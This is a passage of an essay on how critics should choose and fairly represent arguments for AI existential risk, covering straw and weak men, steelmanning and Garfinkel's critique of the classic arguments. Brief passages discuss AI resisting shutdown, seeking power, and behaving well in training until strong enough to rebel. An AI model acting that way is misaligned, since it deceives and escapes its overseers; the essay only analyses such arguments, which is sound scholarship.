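This leaves critics a lot of freedom. A critic who thinks the near-certainty view is badly argued can write a whole book against it, because many people have heard it and some act on it. But she would be wrong to tell her readers that they can now ignore Carlsmith. A critic also fails the test if she improves someone's argument and presents the result as what they said (an iron man), because she has still misreported them.

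### Three proponents and four sentences

Suppose there are only three proponents, and each estimates the probability that AI will kill everyone this century. Nadia says 99% and wants a worldwide ban. Owen says 20% and wants companies to keep building AI under strict supervision. Lucy says 3%, which she considers far too high a risk of extinction, and wants compulsory safety tests. Nadia's argument is the weakest. A critic then writes the four sentences in this table.

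| The critic's sentence | Whom the critic misdescribes | On which claim | Whom the conclusion is about | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lucy expects AI to turn out fine, so her safety tests are pointless." | Lucy | How worried she is | Lucy | Straw man |
| "Nadia is 99% sure, which nobody could be, so there is nothing in this worry about AI." | Owen and Lucy, by implication | Whether their case depends on Nadia's | Everyone who is worried | Weak man |
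| "Some of these people think their phones are plotting to kill them, so why listen to any of them?" | All three | Whether any of them believes this | Everyone who is worried | Hollow man |
| "Owen wants companies to keep building AI, yet he says it is 99% certain to kill us. He contradicts himself." | Owen | The probability | Owen | Collateral straw man |

The sentence about Lucy understates her worry, which is unusual because most straw men exaggerate. It still makes her easier to attack, since someone who expected everything to go well would have little reason to demand tests. Her 3% also covers only everyone dying, so the other 97% includes many futures she wouldn't call fine.

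The critic's sentence about Nadia reports her correctly. If it ended with "so Nadia should lower her number", there would be no fallacy, and Owen and Lucy might well agree. Calling this a weak man also assumes that her argument is the weakest of the three. If it were the best, "weak man" would be the wrong name, but the critic's conclusion still wouldn't follow, because showing that nobody can be 99% sure doesn't show that 3% is too high.

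Someone could answer each of these sentences with "That's a straw man!" and have a point all four times, but the critic wouldn't know what to change. She has to correct her description of Lucy. She can keep her description of Nadia but must narrow the conclusion. She needs to find somebody who is afraid of their phone, or drop the sentence. The 99% figure is real, but she has to attribute it to Nadia, which removes Owen's contradiction.

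Anyone who accuses a critic of strawmanning should specify whom the critic misdescribed, on which claim, and what the critic concluded about whom. Sam specified none of this when he said that nobody serious believes in certain doom. He could have said, "You showed that nobody can be sure AI will kill everyone. I put it at one in ten, and you talked as if you had answered me too." Ruth could have checked that against her notes, and she might have found that Sam's charge was false.

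### Do straw men persuade people?

The evidence so far is that distorting an opponent's view doesn't usually help a critic win over an audience, and sometimes makes the audience trust the critic somewhat less.

In 2009, Bizer, Kozak and Holterman asked people to choose between two fictitious candidates for public office on the basis of their statements. For some participants, one candidate's statement included a straw man. The researchers told some participants that the election was in their own state and others that it was in a distant one. *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* (Younis, 2026) reports that the straw man made no difference across the whole sample. It helped the candidate who used it when participants thought the election was in a distant state, but not when they thought it was in their own. It also worked better on people who like to make up their minds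 quickly. Bizer and his colleagues concluded that a straw man is more persuasive when people aren't reading carefully.

Schumann, Zufferey and Oswald (2019) ran three experiments in French to test how the wording of a straw man affects its acceptability. In one invented exchange, Barbara says that young parents need more support because having a child means a lot of financial charges. Alexandre then misreports her reason. In one version, he changes a single phrase, so that having a child means "financial ruin". In another, he draws a conclusion she never stated, that "it only is about the money". Participants found a straw man more acceptable when it stayed close to the speaker's explicit words, as "financial ruin" does. They also found it more acceptable when it distorted the speaker's supporting argument rather than her main claim. They found it less acceptable when the word *puisque* ("since")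 introduced it. That word presents what follows as something the other person has already said, which may have prompted participants to check.

Overall, participants still noticed that something was wrong. *Do People Perceive the Disagreement in Straw Man Fallacies?* (Schumann, 2022) reports that in these experiments and a later set, they always agreed less with a speaker who misrepresented an opponent. But the most successful distortions are worrying for the debate about AI, because a critic could make a similar one by replacing "may" with "will" in a proponent's premise. This changes the explicit wording only slightly and leaves the proponent's main claim looking much the same.

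Younis ran three experiments with 200 people in each. Participants read six dialogues in which speaker A gave two reasons for donating to one charity and speaker B recommended another. B either summarised A fairly, misrepresented A, or didn't mention A's reasons at all, and then gave the same argument in every version. On seven-point scales, misrepresenting A lowered B's trustworthiness by 0.39 compared with a fair summary and by 0.35 compared with no summary. It lowered ratings of how reasonable B's reply was by 0.74 and 0.67 respectively. It had no significant effect on how persuasive people found B or on which charity they would choose. A fair summary gave B no significant advantage over no summary.

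The participants in Younis's experiments had just read A's words. Most people who hear a critic describe Yudkowsky's argument haven't just read Yudkowsky, so they are much less likely to catch a distortion. Younis's dialogues were also about charities, which people may judge more calmly than a threat to their lives. None of these experiments tested a weak man. To catch one, an audience would have to know what the rest of the side thinks, because the quotation would match the original.

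In *Fooling the Victim*, Stevens (2021) argues that a straw man can fool even the person whose view it misstates. Argumentation theorists have mostly assumed that it works only on onlookers, since the victim knows what she meant. Stevens imagines Susan, who quits her job in the early 1970s because of what people would later call sexual harassment. Susan has no such term, so she gives her father a muddled account of what happened. He replies that every workplace has annoying people. Unable to say what is wrong with that description, she accepts it and asks for her job back. Stevens thinks the same can happen to people who once reasoned carefully about something and have since forgotten some of the steps.

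Many people who worry about AI probably no longer remember exactly why. Someone who settled on a 20% chance of existential catastrophe after a month of reading six years ago may remember the number far better than the reasons. She may then drop that estimate for no good reason if a critic refutes a story about nanomachines, calls it the argument for AI risk, and leads her to believe it was hers.

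### What happens to the rest of the side

Alexander's essay is about the harm that a weak man does to people it doesn't describe. He starts with an argument on Tumblr, where Alice wrote that she hated people who frivolously diagnose themselves with autism without knowing anything about it. Beth, who had diagnosed herself after careful research, took offence. Alexander wonders why Beth didn't just agree, since Alice wasn't talking about her, and why Alice didn't say so.

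Alexander argues that such remarks change which examples people think of first. Someone whose typical religious believer is the Dalai Lama will think of religion differently from someone whose typical believer is Torquemada, even if both know that the other man existed. Alexander also describes what he calls the inoculation effect: people who have seen a terrible argument for an idea refuted are more likely to doubt the idea later, even when they meet much better arguments for it. He gives examples of both effects but no measurements, and the experiments on straw men didn't test weak men, so they neither support nor contradict him.

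If he is right, being explicit about one's target only partly solves the problem. Alice did say exactly whom she meant. A critic who says she is discussing only the near-certainty view has been honest, but some of her audience will still think she has dealt with AI risk in general.

This would also explain why moderate proponents sometimes defend people they disagree with. Beth defended careless self-diagnosers because she expected to be discredited if they were. Similarly, somebody who puts the risk at 20% may think that Yudkowsky and Soares have overstated their case and still resent an attack on their book, because he expects the public to dismiss him along with them. Alexander calls such an attack a superweapon because it can discredit a whole group through remarks that are each harmless or even true. His first commenter concluded gloomily that no group can then be expected to police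 its own extremists. Another commenter was more hopeful. When people protest that not everyone in their group is like that, she wrote, they tend to be asked what they are doing about those who are, and a halfway decent answer might calm things down.

Alexander also sees that moderates can take this too far. He imagines an atheist whose windows the Westboro Baptists keep breaking. When the atheist complains, a crowd of other believers tell him to stop because he is making religion look bad. He replies that he isn't very interested in religion and only wants the Baptists to stop throwing bricks. Alexander thinks the atheist has every right to complain, even if other believers suffer for it unfairly.

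Some critics have a complaint specific to the near-certainty view. Barnett and his colleagues at Mechanize build AI for a living, and the treaty Yudkowsky and Soares want would stop work like theirs. Barnett and his colleagues are entitled to attack the argument for that treaty without first answering everyone who puts the risk at 5%.

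## Answering the strongest version

A critic who only wants to stop a treaty can answer the people who are asking for it. One who wants to know whether AI really could destroy humanity has more work to do. Suppose a neighbour tells you that a bridge is unsafe because her horoscope warned her about bridges. You can dismiss the horoscope in a sentence, but you still don't know whether the bridge is safe, and an engineer might have a much better reason to avoid it. The argument for answering the strongest version goes like this:

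1. The critic wants to know whether a conclusion is true.
2. Refuting a bad argument for the conclusion leaves that open, because there may be a better one.
3. So a critic who has refuted only bad arguments hasn't found out what she wanted to know.
4. She must therefore answer the best argument available, even if no opponent has given it.

Premise 2 is hard to deny. Premise 1 describes an aim that not every critic has. Following step 4 may still leave the question open, since a conclusion can be true even if every known argument for it fails. How reassured the critic should be depends on how hard people have looked for good arguments, and they have looked fairly hard for arguments that AI is dangerous.

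John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of this rule in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), where he wrote that "he who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." He thought that on disputed subjects like morals and politics, three-quarters of the case for any opinion is showing what is wrong with its rivals, so someone who can't do that doesn't know why her own opinion is right, even if it is.

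Mill also thought people should hear opposing arguments from those who believe them and do their utmost to defend them, not just from their own teachers, with the refutations attached. He thought they should make up an opponent, with the help of a devil's advocate, only if no such defenders exist. AI existential risk has plenty of sincere defenders, so on Mill's view a critic should read them before inventing an opponent.

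He considered the reply that most people can leave all this to experts, but said the experts must still face the difficulties "in their most puzzling form". That reply might excuse someone in the audience at Ruth's lecture, but not Ruth.

Philosophers also use a milder rule, the principle of charity, which is to interpret anything ambiguous in the other person's favour. *Against Steelmanning* (2018) notes that many people equate this with steelmanning, which is changing an opponent's argument into a better one and answering that. For example, "We can't control a superintelligence" might mean that nobody ever could, or that nobody knows how to yet. If the text allows both readings, a charitable critic chooses the second, because it is easier to defend. A critic who is steelmanning might add that companies racing one another won't stop to learn how, although the proponent never mentioned companies.

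### What "strongest" means

People who ask for the strongest version may want any of three things:

- the argument with the best support;
- the argument with the boldest conclusion;
- the version that the critic herself finds most plausible.

The case for the rule depends on how well a version is supported, and bold conclusions are harder to support. Instrumental convergence is an example. Thorstad finds that published definitions of it often include only the claim that power would be useful to an AI, but the argument for catastrophe needs the much stronger claim he states about permanent disempowerment.

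A proponent can't strengthen the case just by retreating to the claim that power is useful, because that claim alone gives no reason to worry about catastrophe. The strongest version is roughly the most modest one that would still justify serious concern. Carlsmith's six premises illustrate how much modesty helps. If all six were equally probable, each given the ones before, a 90% chance of catastrophe would require a probability of about 98% for every premise, while a 10% chance would require only about 68%. Refuting a modest claim also undermines most bolder ones, because they usually depend on it.

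Going by what the critic finds plausible is riskier. The 2023 LessWrong post *in favor of steelmanning* says that the person doing the steelmanning decides which version of a view is strongest. For example, a friend who knows you are sad might tell you to get a dog. You don't much like dogs, so her talk of how joyful they are doesn't persuade you. But she also mentions that having one makes the house feel less empty, and you realise that you should get a cat instead.

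Building the strongest version of an argument is a good way to get ideas from other people, but it can lead a critic away from the argument she is supposed to be testing. Suppose Ruth thinks it silly to worry about AI systems with aims of their own, but reasonable to worry about dictators who use AI. If she answers the version she finds most plausible, she will talk about dictators and say nothing about misalignment, which is what Sam works on. A commenter on the post asked why anyone would build a stronger version of an argument when they could look one up. Ruth would do well to look one up, and Mill would have agreed.

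### Opponents who don't want the help

Some of the best-known proponents have asked people not to steelman them. Bensinger collected their objections and his own in *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022). "ITT" stands for Ideological Turing Test, which the economist Bryan Caplan named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human. You pass if you can state an opposing view as clearly and persuasively as the people who hold it. Bensinger cares whether you get their beliefs and reasoning right, not whether you can imitate their jargon.

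He points out that what somebody believes is a question of fact. He thinks steelmanning tempts people to treat it as a game in which every player deserves some points. They swap a mistaken belief for a better one, which makes the mistake harder to notice and the person harder to understand. He likes the word "charity" even less, because people use it for working out what somebody means, for improving what they said and for being friendly to them. It also lets people respond to a criticism that makes their conclusion sound absurd by calling the critic uncharitable, without having to produce a more sensible version.

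Bensinger quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who wrote in 2017 that steelmanned versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views". He also quotes Yudkowsky, who thinks steelmanning is for when you have met only a bad version of an idea, such as an argument about AGI in the media. With someone you respect, Yudkowsky thinks you can reject their reason for a claim, offer another reason for accepting it, and ask whether that is enough to move on. But he thinks you should be ready for them to say no, because a later step in their argument may depend on the original reason.

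A critic who improves one step of an argument about AI can easily break the next. Suppose a proponent says that nobody knows how to give an AI lasting scruples, so nobody should build a superintelligence. A critic finds this weak and substitutes a reason she considers better, that careless companies will skip the safety tests. Either reason would make superintelligence dangerous. But if carelessness is the whole problem, a careful company could go ahead, and the proponent's ban no longer follows.

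Zack Davis replied in 2024 with *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*. He is usually much more interested in the world than in what other people believe about it. He says he couldn't pass an Ideological Turing Test for Islam or extrasensory perception, but has strong enough reasons to doubt both without spending time learning how. He doesn't want his own critics to have to pass one either, because that would make it harder for them to tell him about his mistakes. If someone brings him a faulty objection, he would rather repair it and find out whether the repaired version exposes a problem. He quotes Steven Kaas's 2008 remark that to win, you must fight not only the argument you encounter but also "the most horrible thing that can be constructed from its corpse". Programmers repair each other's ideas all the time when they accept a colleague's suggestion with their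 own changes.

Davis admits that some people who think they are improving an argument are making it worse, and he recommends the Ideological Turing Test for them. But people making this mistake can't easily recognise it. A step may seem to need repair only because the critic has missed its point.

A commenter on Davis's post suggested that steelmanning is best for positions rather than people, which settles most of the disagreement. A critic asking whether AI could destroy humanity is assessing a position, so she should use the best argument she can find or build. If she is asking whether Yudkowsky and Soares have shown that it would, she should assess the case they made without improving it. Criticism of AI existential risk often tries to answer both questions at once. A critic can do that honestly if she reports the argument as its author would, says what is wrong with it, and then offers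 a better one as her own.

But the critic can't use either method to decide whom to answer. Proponents can't all judge the same Ideological Turing Test, because Soares might accept a summary that Carlsmith would reject.

### When an improvement wrongs somebody else

Aikin and Casey, in *Don’t Feed The Trolls*, warn against the iron man (an improved argument passed off as the original), but they see plenty of reasons to improve other people's arguments. Arguing against a capable opponent is more likely to bring out the truth, and improving an argument can help groups that struggle to get a hearing. Teachers also do it to show students how to make a point better. But improving one person's claim can be unfair to someone who has already criticised it.

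Their main example is a 2012 television interview with the Republican politician Eric Cantor. The interviewer, Lesley Stahl, asked him how his party could claim to follow Ronald Reagan while refusing ever to raise taxes, when Reagan had raised them. Cantor denied that Reagan had done so, and his spokesman interrupted to say that Stahl had her facts wrong, although she was right. A blogger then defended Cantor by pointing out that the top rate of income tax fell from 70% to 28% under Reagan. The claim that taxes fell overall is much easier to defend, but Cantor hadn't made it. By attributing it to him, the blogger made Stahl's accurate correction look like an attack on a straw man.

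Thorstad described something similar in an October 2025 interview with the podcast Into AI Safety. He had published a paper against the singularity hypothesis, the idea that the intelligence of AI systems will grow faster and faster until it is far beyond ours. Some people answered that they had only ever meant a "weak" version, in which AI keeps improving but needn't accelerate or go far beyond the best humans. Thorstad doesn't object to their defending this, but he says it is a different claim that needs a different discussion. He cites the editors' introduction to a 2012 anthology on the subject for the definition he had criticised. If he is right about what people used to say, the weak version is an iron man, and it makes him look as if he attacked something nobody believed.

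Aikin and Casey offer four rough criteria for when improving an argument is a mistake. It is a mistake when:

1. the improved argument clearly isn't likely to be relevant or to succeed;
2. improving and answering it would take more time than there is, and other issues clearly matter more;
3. answering this speaker would encourage more badly formed arguments, even if there is plenty of time;
4. the improvement makes earlier critics look as though they had attacked a straw man.

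The time limit matters to anyone restricted to 800 words. The warning about encouraging bad arguments was written with internet trolls in mind, and a critic could abuse it by treating everyone with a high p(doom) as a troll. The danger to earlier critics is the easiest to avoid, because you can mostly remove it by saying that the improvement is yours. Stahl would have had no complaint if Cantor's defender had written, "Cantor was wrong, but there is a better point nearby."

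### The rule in academic practice

Carlsmith's 2021 report is a reasonable choice for a critic who takes Mill's advice and looks for an existing text. Carlsmith wrote it partly to "facilitate productive debate", and he gave a probability for each premise, so a critic can say exactly where she disagrees. His argument also makes fewer assumptions than some older versions. It doesn't require AI to improve extremely fast, and he tries not to assume that an AI maximises a single measure of how good an outcome is. It doesn't require one AI to take over the world either. He points out that chimpanzees are at our mercy even though no single human rules them. A critic who disproves only those older assumptions leaves his argument largely intact.

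Refuting Carlsmith's argument wouldn't refute every case for AI existential risk. He says that his is "not the only version" of the worry, and that a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false. For instance, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive to do so. But he also says he would be much less worried, at least about the next half-century, if he learned that one or more of the premises was false, so refuting one would still be worth a critic's time.

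His numbers are also out of date. In 2021 he gave an 80% chance that there would be strong incentives to build AI systems that plan and understand power. He didn't go higher because such systems might turn out not to be very useful. Companies now compete to sell AI agents, so a critic who wants the strongest version today should probably raise the 80% and say that she has done so.

Thorstad chose Carlsmith's formulation as a leading one, and in the same podcast interview he explained how he had chosen earlier targets. People kept asking him to answer forum posts, blog posts and online chats. He has nothing against blogs and writes one himself, but he wanted arguments that met the standard of a good peer-reviewed journal. Around 2021 he settled on the singularity hypothesis. He thought it was already losing popularity, but Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers had both written about it,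 which gave him enough material to examine.

Some critics thought they could refute the hypothesis by pointing out that nobody can say exactly what intelligence is. Chalmers's answer was to rerun the argument using scores from a large set of reasoning tests. Thorstad accepted this repair and looked for other objections.

Peer review is an imperfect guide to an argument's strength, however. It favours carefully stated arguments, which are easier to test, but MIRI publishes much of its case online, and a good argument may never reach a journal. Journals are also slow. Thorstad's paper came out in 2025, and he recalls that around the time he was writing it, other arguments for worrying about AI were improving and had better data behind them.

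In his paper on power-seeking, Thorstad lists the premises of Carlsmith's argument as six things that Carlsmith "holds", and says in a footnote that he has stopped making each premise conditional on the earlier ones. This change matters because Carlsmith thought two of the premises were more likely to be false than true. In 2021 he gave the third and fifth only 40% each, even assuming everything before them, and he was still worried about the risk.

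This limits how far Thorstad's objections count against a moderate proponent. He argues that the leading arguments fail to establish that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power to a catastrophic degree. A moderate proponent could agree that nobody has established this and reply that a one-in-ten chance of it is bad enough. Thorstad could fairly ask for an argument for the one-in-ten figure, and he says that so much political concern calls for a correspondingly strong argument. But that dispute is about how much evidence a modest claim needs, and his objections to the stronger claim don't settle it.

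His treatment of a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues is a better model of how to improve an opponent's argument. In their simplified world, an agent moves between states that carry different rewards, and once it enters the shutdown state it can never leave. Turner and colleagues consider the different ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. At least as many shuffles favour keeping options open as favour shutting down. They then conjecture that agents of this kind would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. Thorstad thinks they give little argument for this, so he suggests two on their behalf:

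- **Agents need resources to keep their options open.** He replies that disempowering humans could also remove options, because it might leave fewer agents to interact with. And an agent can value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe.
- **The theorem already shows that agents seek power.** He replies that "power" in the theorem means being well placed to achieve your goals, whatever they are. An agent that wanted to save the whales would seek it too.

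Readers can see which parts of the argument come from Turner and colleagues and which come from Thorstad, so he can strengthen their case without attributing to them claims they didn't make.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, did similar work on the other side of the debate. They noticed that sceptics mostly made their case in the media, so they turned three popular sceptical arguments into numbered premises and tested them. They say they are "less concerned with exegetic accuracy" (faithfulness to the sources) and don't attribute the premises to anyone in particular. This protects them from the charge of attacking a straw man in Johnson and Blair's sense, which requires attributing a position to an opponent, but it doesn't ensure that they found the strongest version of each argument.

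Swoboda and colleagues do sometimes help the sceptics. According to one of the three arguments, AI threatens our existence only through human failings such as recklessness and poor foresight, so we should work on those and needn't spend much on scenarios of AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues object that researchers working separately might each behave sensibly and still together create something dangerous. They then suggest a reply for the sceptic, that failing to work together is a human failing too. They answer that if every possible mistake counts as a human failing, the premise is true but gives no guidance on what to do.

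They are less helpful with the argument that talk of existential risk distracts people from the harm AI is doing now. Their version starts from the premise that such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies turn public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to do the same with legislation. They gathered these claims from sources including a *Nature* editorial, a blog post by Thorstad and a news report that quoted the AI researcher Timnit Gebru. Like De Morgan's critic, who took premises from different members of a party, they may have assembled an argument that none of their sources would accept in full. They find little evidence that talk of existential risk has these effects, and conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported.

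Mill's demand to hear arguments from people who believe them would have helped here. Co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published a well-known 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. His affiliation doesn't make the paper unfair, but its readers get the sceptics' arguments together with refutations of them.

Thorstad, speaking for himself on Into AI Safety, gave a version of the argument that doesn't depend on the four effects. He said that effective altruists had moved hundreds of millions of dollars a year, if not billions, to AI safety from work such as saving lives for $5,000 each. He added that "AI safety" had come to mean existential risk, which made it harder to get money for AI's other dangers. His figure may be too high, since the podcast's host estimated total AI safety spending in 2024 at about $180 million. But the argument requires only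 that some money or attention has moved, and Swoboda and colleagues grant that there may be some trade-offs between kinds of risk.

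## Answering the most influential version

People who give money to AI safety were persuaded by some argument, which may not have been the best one available. Suppose half the parents in a town stop vaccinating their children after reading a leaflet. A doctor could find the strongest case against the vaccine in an immunology journal and refute it, but this wouldn't get any more children vaccinated, because none of the parents has heard of the journal. To change what happens in the town, she has to answer the leaflet, even if its argument is bad.

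The same reasoning applies to AI existential risk. Arguments affect the world through the versions people have read and acted on. If a poor argument has led researchers to change careers or politicians to write bills, a critic has good reason to answer it, even if she knows of a better one.

A critic of the case for AI existential risk can waste time refuting an argument that people repeat but don't rely on. In the same way, a doctor who rebuts a leaflet may be wasting her time if the parents distrust the local clinic and only used the leaflet as something to show their friends.

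Critics can also add to a proponent's influence by responding. Someone who always answers Yudkowsky helps to make him the face of the subject. A commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues found Yudkowsky's manner insulting and thought many people would prefer not to reward it with attention, but wrote that somebody had to reply because he and Soares already had so much.

### Influence on whom?

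Suppose Ruth's lecture brings her four more invitations. One is from a public library, where she would speak to whoever turns up. Most of the audience will know the subject from the news, an interview with Hinton, or the bestselling book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

A legislative committee's staff invite her because they are drafting a bill. They want to know what AI systems have already done and what the companies have admitted, and they have little interest in theories of what a superintelligence would want.

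A charitable foundation is deciding whether to move some of its money from malaria to AI safety. Its staff have been reading 80,000 Hours, so their decision depends on the hedged version of the case.

Finally, some safety researchers ask her to lunch. They got many of their ideas from people the library audience has never heard of. One of them is Paul Christiano, who expects AI to improve fairly gradually but still thinks it could be an existential risk.

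If Ruth gives all four groups the same talk about Yudkowsky, it may suit the library quite well but be nearly useless to the foundation. She also can't assume that an influential argument has persuaded people. MacAskill describes a donor who was put off by calls to stop AI, so those calls changed what the donor did without persuading him.

### Garfinkel and the classic arguments

Ben Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explained his choice of target in unusual detail in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He was examining what he called the classic arguments, which Bostrom and Yudkowsky had developed from about the mid-2000s. In these arguments, somebody builds an AI about as capable as a person, and a far more capable one soon follows. It pursues whatever goal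 it has, and most goals that people might give it are harmful when something so capable pursues them. The usual example is an AI meant to make paperclips that seizes everyone's resources to make more of them.

Garfinkel gave Lempel four reasons for concentrating on these arguments:

- They were by far the most developed. Bostrom had spent more than a hundred pages on one fairly specific picture of the risk, while many newer arguments existed only as a couple of blog posts.
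- They had influenced many of the people who chose to work on AI safety, and were still doing so.
- They were the version that had mostly reached the public.
- They had first convinced Garfinkel himself, and he wanted to know whether he had been right to believe them.

Only the middle two are about influence on other people. The first is that it is hard to find the mistake in an argument nobody has written out, a practical point that critics tend to underrate. In their introduction to the interview, the editors at 80,000 Hours said these arguments had motivated millions of dollars of philanthropic spending and lots of career changes. If so, it was odd that so few sceptics had gone through them step by step.

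In his main objections to the classic arguments, Garfinkel doubted that AI would go almost overnight from having little effect on the world to matching a human at nearly everything. He put the chance of a jump on the scale described in those arguments at below 10%. If progress was gradual, he expected smaller failures to come first and give people a chance to learn from them.

Garfinkel also objected to treating an AI's abilities and its goals separately, as if engineers would build a highly capable machine and then have to give it goals before time ran out. In practice, he said, the two develop together. In a later Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, he said that if you trained a household robot by rewarding it only for removing dust, you would notice your mistake long before it learned to take over the world, and probably before it learned to use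 a door knob.

His third objection was to the idea that an AI would probably seek power because most possible goals would lead it to. Most ways of arranging an aeroplane's windows leave at least one of them open, but we don't expect to fly with open windows, because engineers don't choose designs at random.

He didn't conclude that AI was safe. He compared himself to someone who finds a doubtful assumption and some missing steps in a mathematical proof, which is no reason to call the theorem false. His estimate of the risk fell by roughly a factor of ten, and on the forum he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at 0.1–1%, which he thought was more than enough to justify a lot of work. The tenfold drop implies that his estimate was about 1–10% when the classic arguments convinced him. So Yudkowsky could persuade someone that the danger was serious without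 persuading him that it was nearly certain.

He drew advice from this for the people the arguments had been influencing. He said a machine-learning researcher who cared about the long-term future would do well to work on AI safety, but he would be uncomfortable urging someone drawn to biology and pandemics to switch. On the forum he said that work like his was mainly useful to organisations choosing between causes and to people early in their careers. The classic arguments are a sensible target because he thought they still influenced those groups.

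### What his listeners said

Some commenters on the forum thought Garfinkel had been unfair to their community. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, said that people there had noticed many problems with the classic arguments years earlier, and linked to his own posts. Garfinkel agreed, and said he had never meant to suggest otherwise. But if people are still changing careers because of an argument, earlier criticism of it is a poor reason to leave it alone.

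A commenter called Elliot thought the household robot example missed Yudkowsky's point, which was that an AI might seem to have the right aims throughout training, and people might discover otherwise only once it was too powerful to stop. Garfinkel replied that if training tended to produce deceptive systems, he would expect to see some failed or harmless attempts at deception early on. He admitted that this depended on progress being gradual, so the disagreement about the robot was largely about how fast AI would progress.

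Another commenter, Sammy, said the classic arguments weren't wrong, but people had applied them too literally. In Sammy's view, they were abstract claims that needed further assumptions before anyone could draw conclusions from them about real AI systems. Garfinkel mostly agreed. He accepted that a very capable system could have almost any goal and that some intermediate goals are useful for many ends, but he thought neither claim came close to establishing a high risk. Many presentations had treated them as if they nearly did. A critic interested in influence can fairly object to this, because readers act on the conclusion and may never learn that the premises were only meant as a start.

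The influential version can be hard to identify even after a critic has chosen which authors to answer. One commenter said that Garfinkel's passage on instrumental convergence read "like a bit of a strawman". In the version that worried the commenter, an AI turns all available matter into computers to get more computing power, which kills us as a side effect. Garfinkel could have described Bostrom's argument perfectly and still missed what the commenter had taken from the same literature.

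Garfinkel was also asked how entrenched the old ideas were, and his answer matters most for choosing a target. He thought most established safety researchers already had quite different pictures of the risk, and they disagreed fairly little when he raised his objections, though he added that the researchers he knew weren't a random sample. Another participant remembered people, including staff at important organisations, saying in the summer of 2017 that something else had replaced the Bostrom and Yudkowsky model. Garfinkel believed the classic arguments were by then more prominent outside the core of the field than inside it. They still affected careers and priorities, but they weren't guiding most of the research.

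He said he probably hadn't made this clear in the podcast. Someone who heard only the interview might easily have thought he was criticising what safety researchers believed in 2020. He could have prevented that by saying whom he thought the arguments still influenced.

The most influential version may sometimes have no author. Garfinkel agreed with a commenter that people often underestimated how uncertain, and how optimistic, prominent members of the community were. If a student changes careers because she wrongly thinks that everyone at the leading organisations expects doom, a critic has no text to refute and can best help her by reporting what people there actually think.

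### How the arguments had shifted

A year before the interview, while at the same Oxford institute, Tom Adamczewski (2019) described in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* how the arguments changed after *Superintelligence*. As Adamczewski reads it, Bostrom's argument located the danger in misalignment, assumed a sudden jump in capability, and concluded that an existential catastrophe was likely.

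The argument depended heavily on the jump in capability. Without that jump, there would probably be rival AI systems nearly as capable as the best one, so it would be much harder for a single system to overpower everyone. People could also correct mistakes by trial and error. And a system that planned to behave well until it was strong enough to rebel would probably have weaker predecessors that tried the same thing and failed.

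Adamczewski found that more recent proponents had dropped some of these features. Christiano and Katja Grace, another AI safety researcher, no longer assumed the jump but still worried about misalignment. They argued that if companies deployed misaligned AI throughout the economy, human values would gradually stop mattering. Others left out misalignment and worried that people would misuse AI, that it would make war between great powers more likely, or that competition would wear away what we value. Adamczewski thought these dangers were rarely existential. He also found that proponents had generally argued for the newer versions in less detail than Bostrom had for his.

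It wasn't clear to him which argument motivated people, and he thought that finding out would help avoid "costly misunderstanding with sympathetic outsiders or sceptics". This is a problem for any critic who wants to answer the most influential version. Someone may have entered the field because of Bostrom's argument, stayed because of Christiano's, and now give newcomers a third that is easier to explain. Refuting the argument that first drew her in might not change her mind.

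Richard Ngo had noticed the same variety at a conference in early 2019. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), he counted at least six serious arguments, any of which you could accept while rejecting the rest. One possible explanation he gave for the shift was that only the emphasis had changed, because people had misinterpreted the early proponents or because those proponents had overemphasised some of their beliefs. He doubted that any one explanation would account for most of the shift.

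People who discussed Adamczewski's piece online also raised doubts. One suggested that the field had simply widened its boundaries. The commenter thought that some people in 2010 surely saw bad people using AI as the main danger, but that nobody then counted them as part of the AI safety community. Another had the impression that many people who worried about a sudden jump thought it less likely than not but were preparing for it because it would be so bad. If that is right, showing that a jump is unlikely wouldn't change their priorities unless the critic could show that it was very unlikely.

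So in 2020 critics had to choose between a detailed argument that many researchers had moved on from and newer arguments that hardly anyone had written up. Garfinkel asked Lempel's listeners to help write up the newer arguments, and said that even a 20-page blog post would be better than a 10-page one. Carlsmith's report, which came out the following year, was much longer than 20 pages.

### Why Mechanize answered Yudkowsky

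By November 2025, a critic who wanted a detailed argument no longer had to go back to Bostrom or Yudkowsky. Barnett and colleagues chose Yudkowsky anyway, as the AI safety community's central figure. They begin by saying that they want to engage with critics who accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world.

A "central figure" could be a movement's founder, its most famous member or the one whose arguments the others rely on. Barnett and colleagues don't say which they mean. They also offer no evidence that people have acted on Yudkowsky's arguments, whereas Garfinkel could at least point to people he knew. They could have justified their choice better by citing the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want.

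The choice of representative matters because Barnett and colleagues began by promising to engage with everyone who thinks their work at Mechanize could end the world. Somebody can think that work is dangerous without having got the idea from Yudkowsky. A moderate proponent who puts the risk at 20% might want the company to slow down for roughly Carlsmith's reasons. Barnett and colleagues accept that AI poses some specific risks, and they mostly limit their verdict to Yudkowsky and Soares, whose thesis they call extreme, but this leaves the moderate proponent's case unanswered.

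Vasco Grilo, a regular contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, reposted the essay there in January 2026. Two commenters, Tristan and Yarrow, then argued at length about whether Barnett and colleagues had chosen well.

Tristan was fairly convinced by the overall case for AI doom but thought Yudkowsky and Soares's book made it badly. They say that AI systems will end up with alien preferences. Tristan thought this was a distraction, because a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish preferences would be dangerous too. Tristan wrote that a book review could have dealt only with the book, but that critics who say there is no standard argument should draw on several texts and answer the best version they can find.

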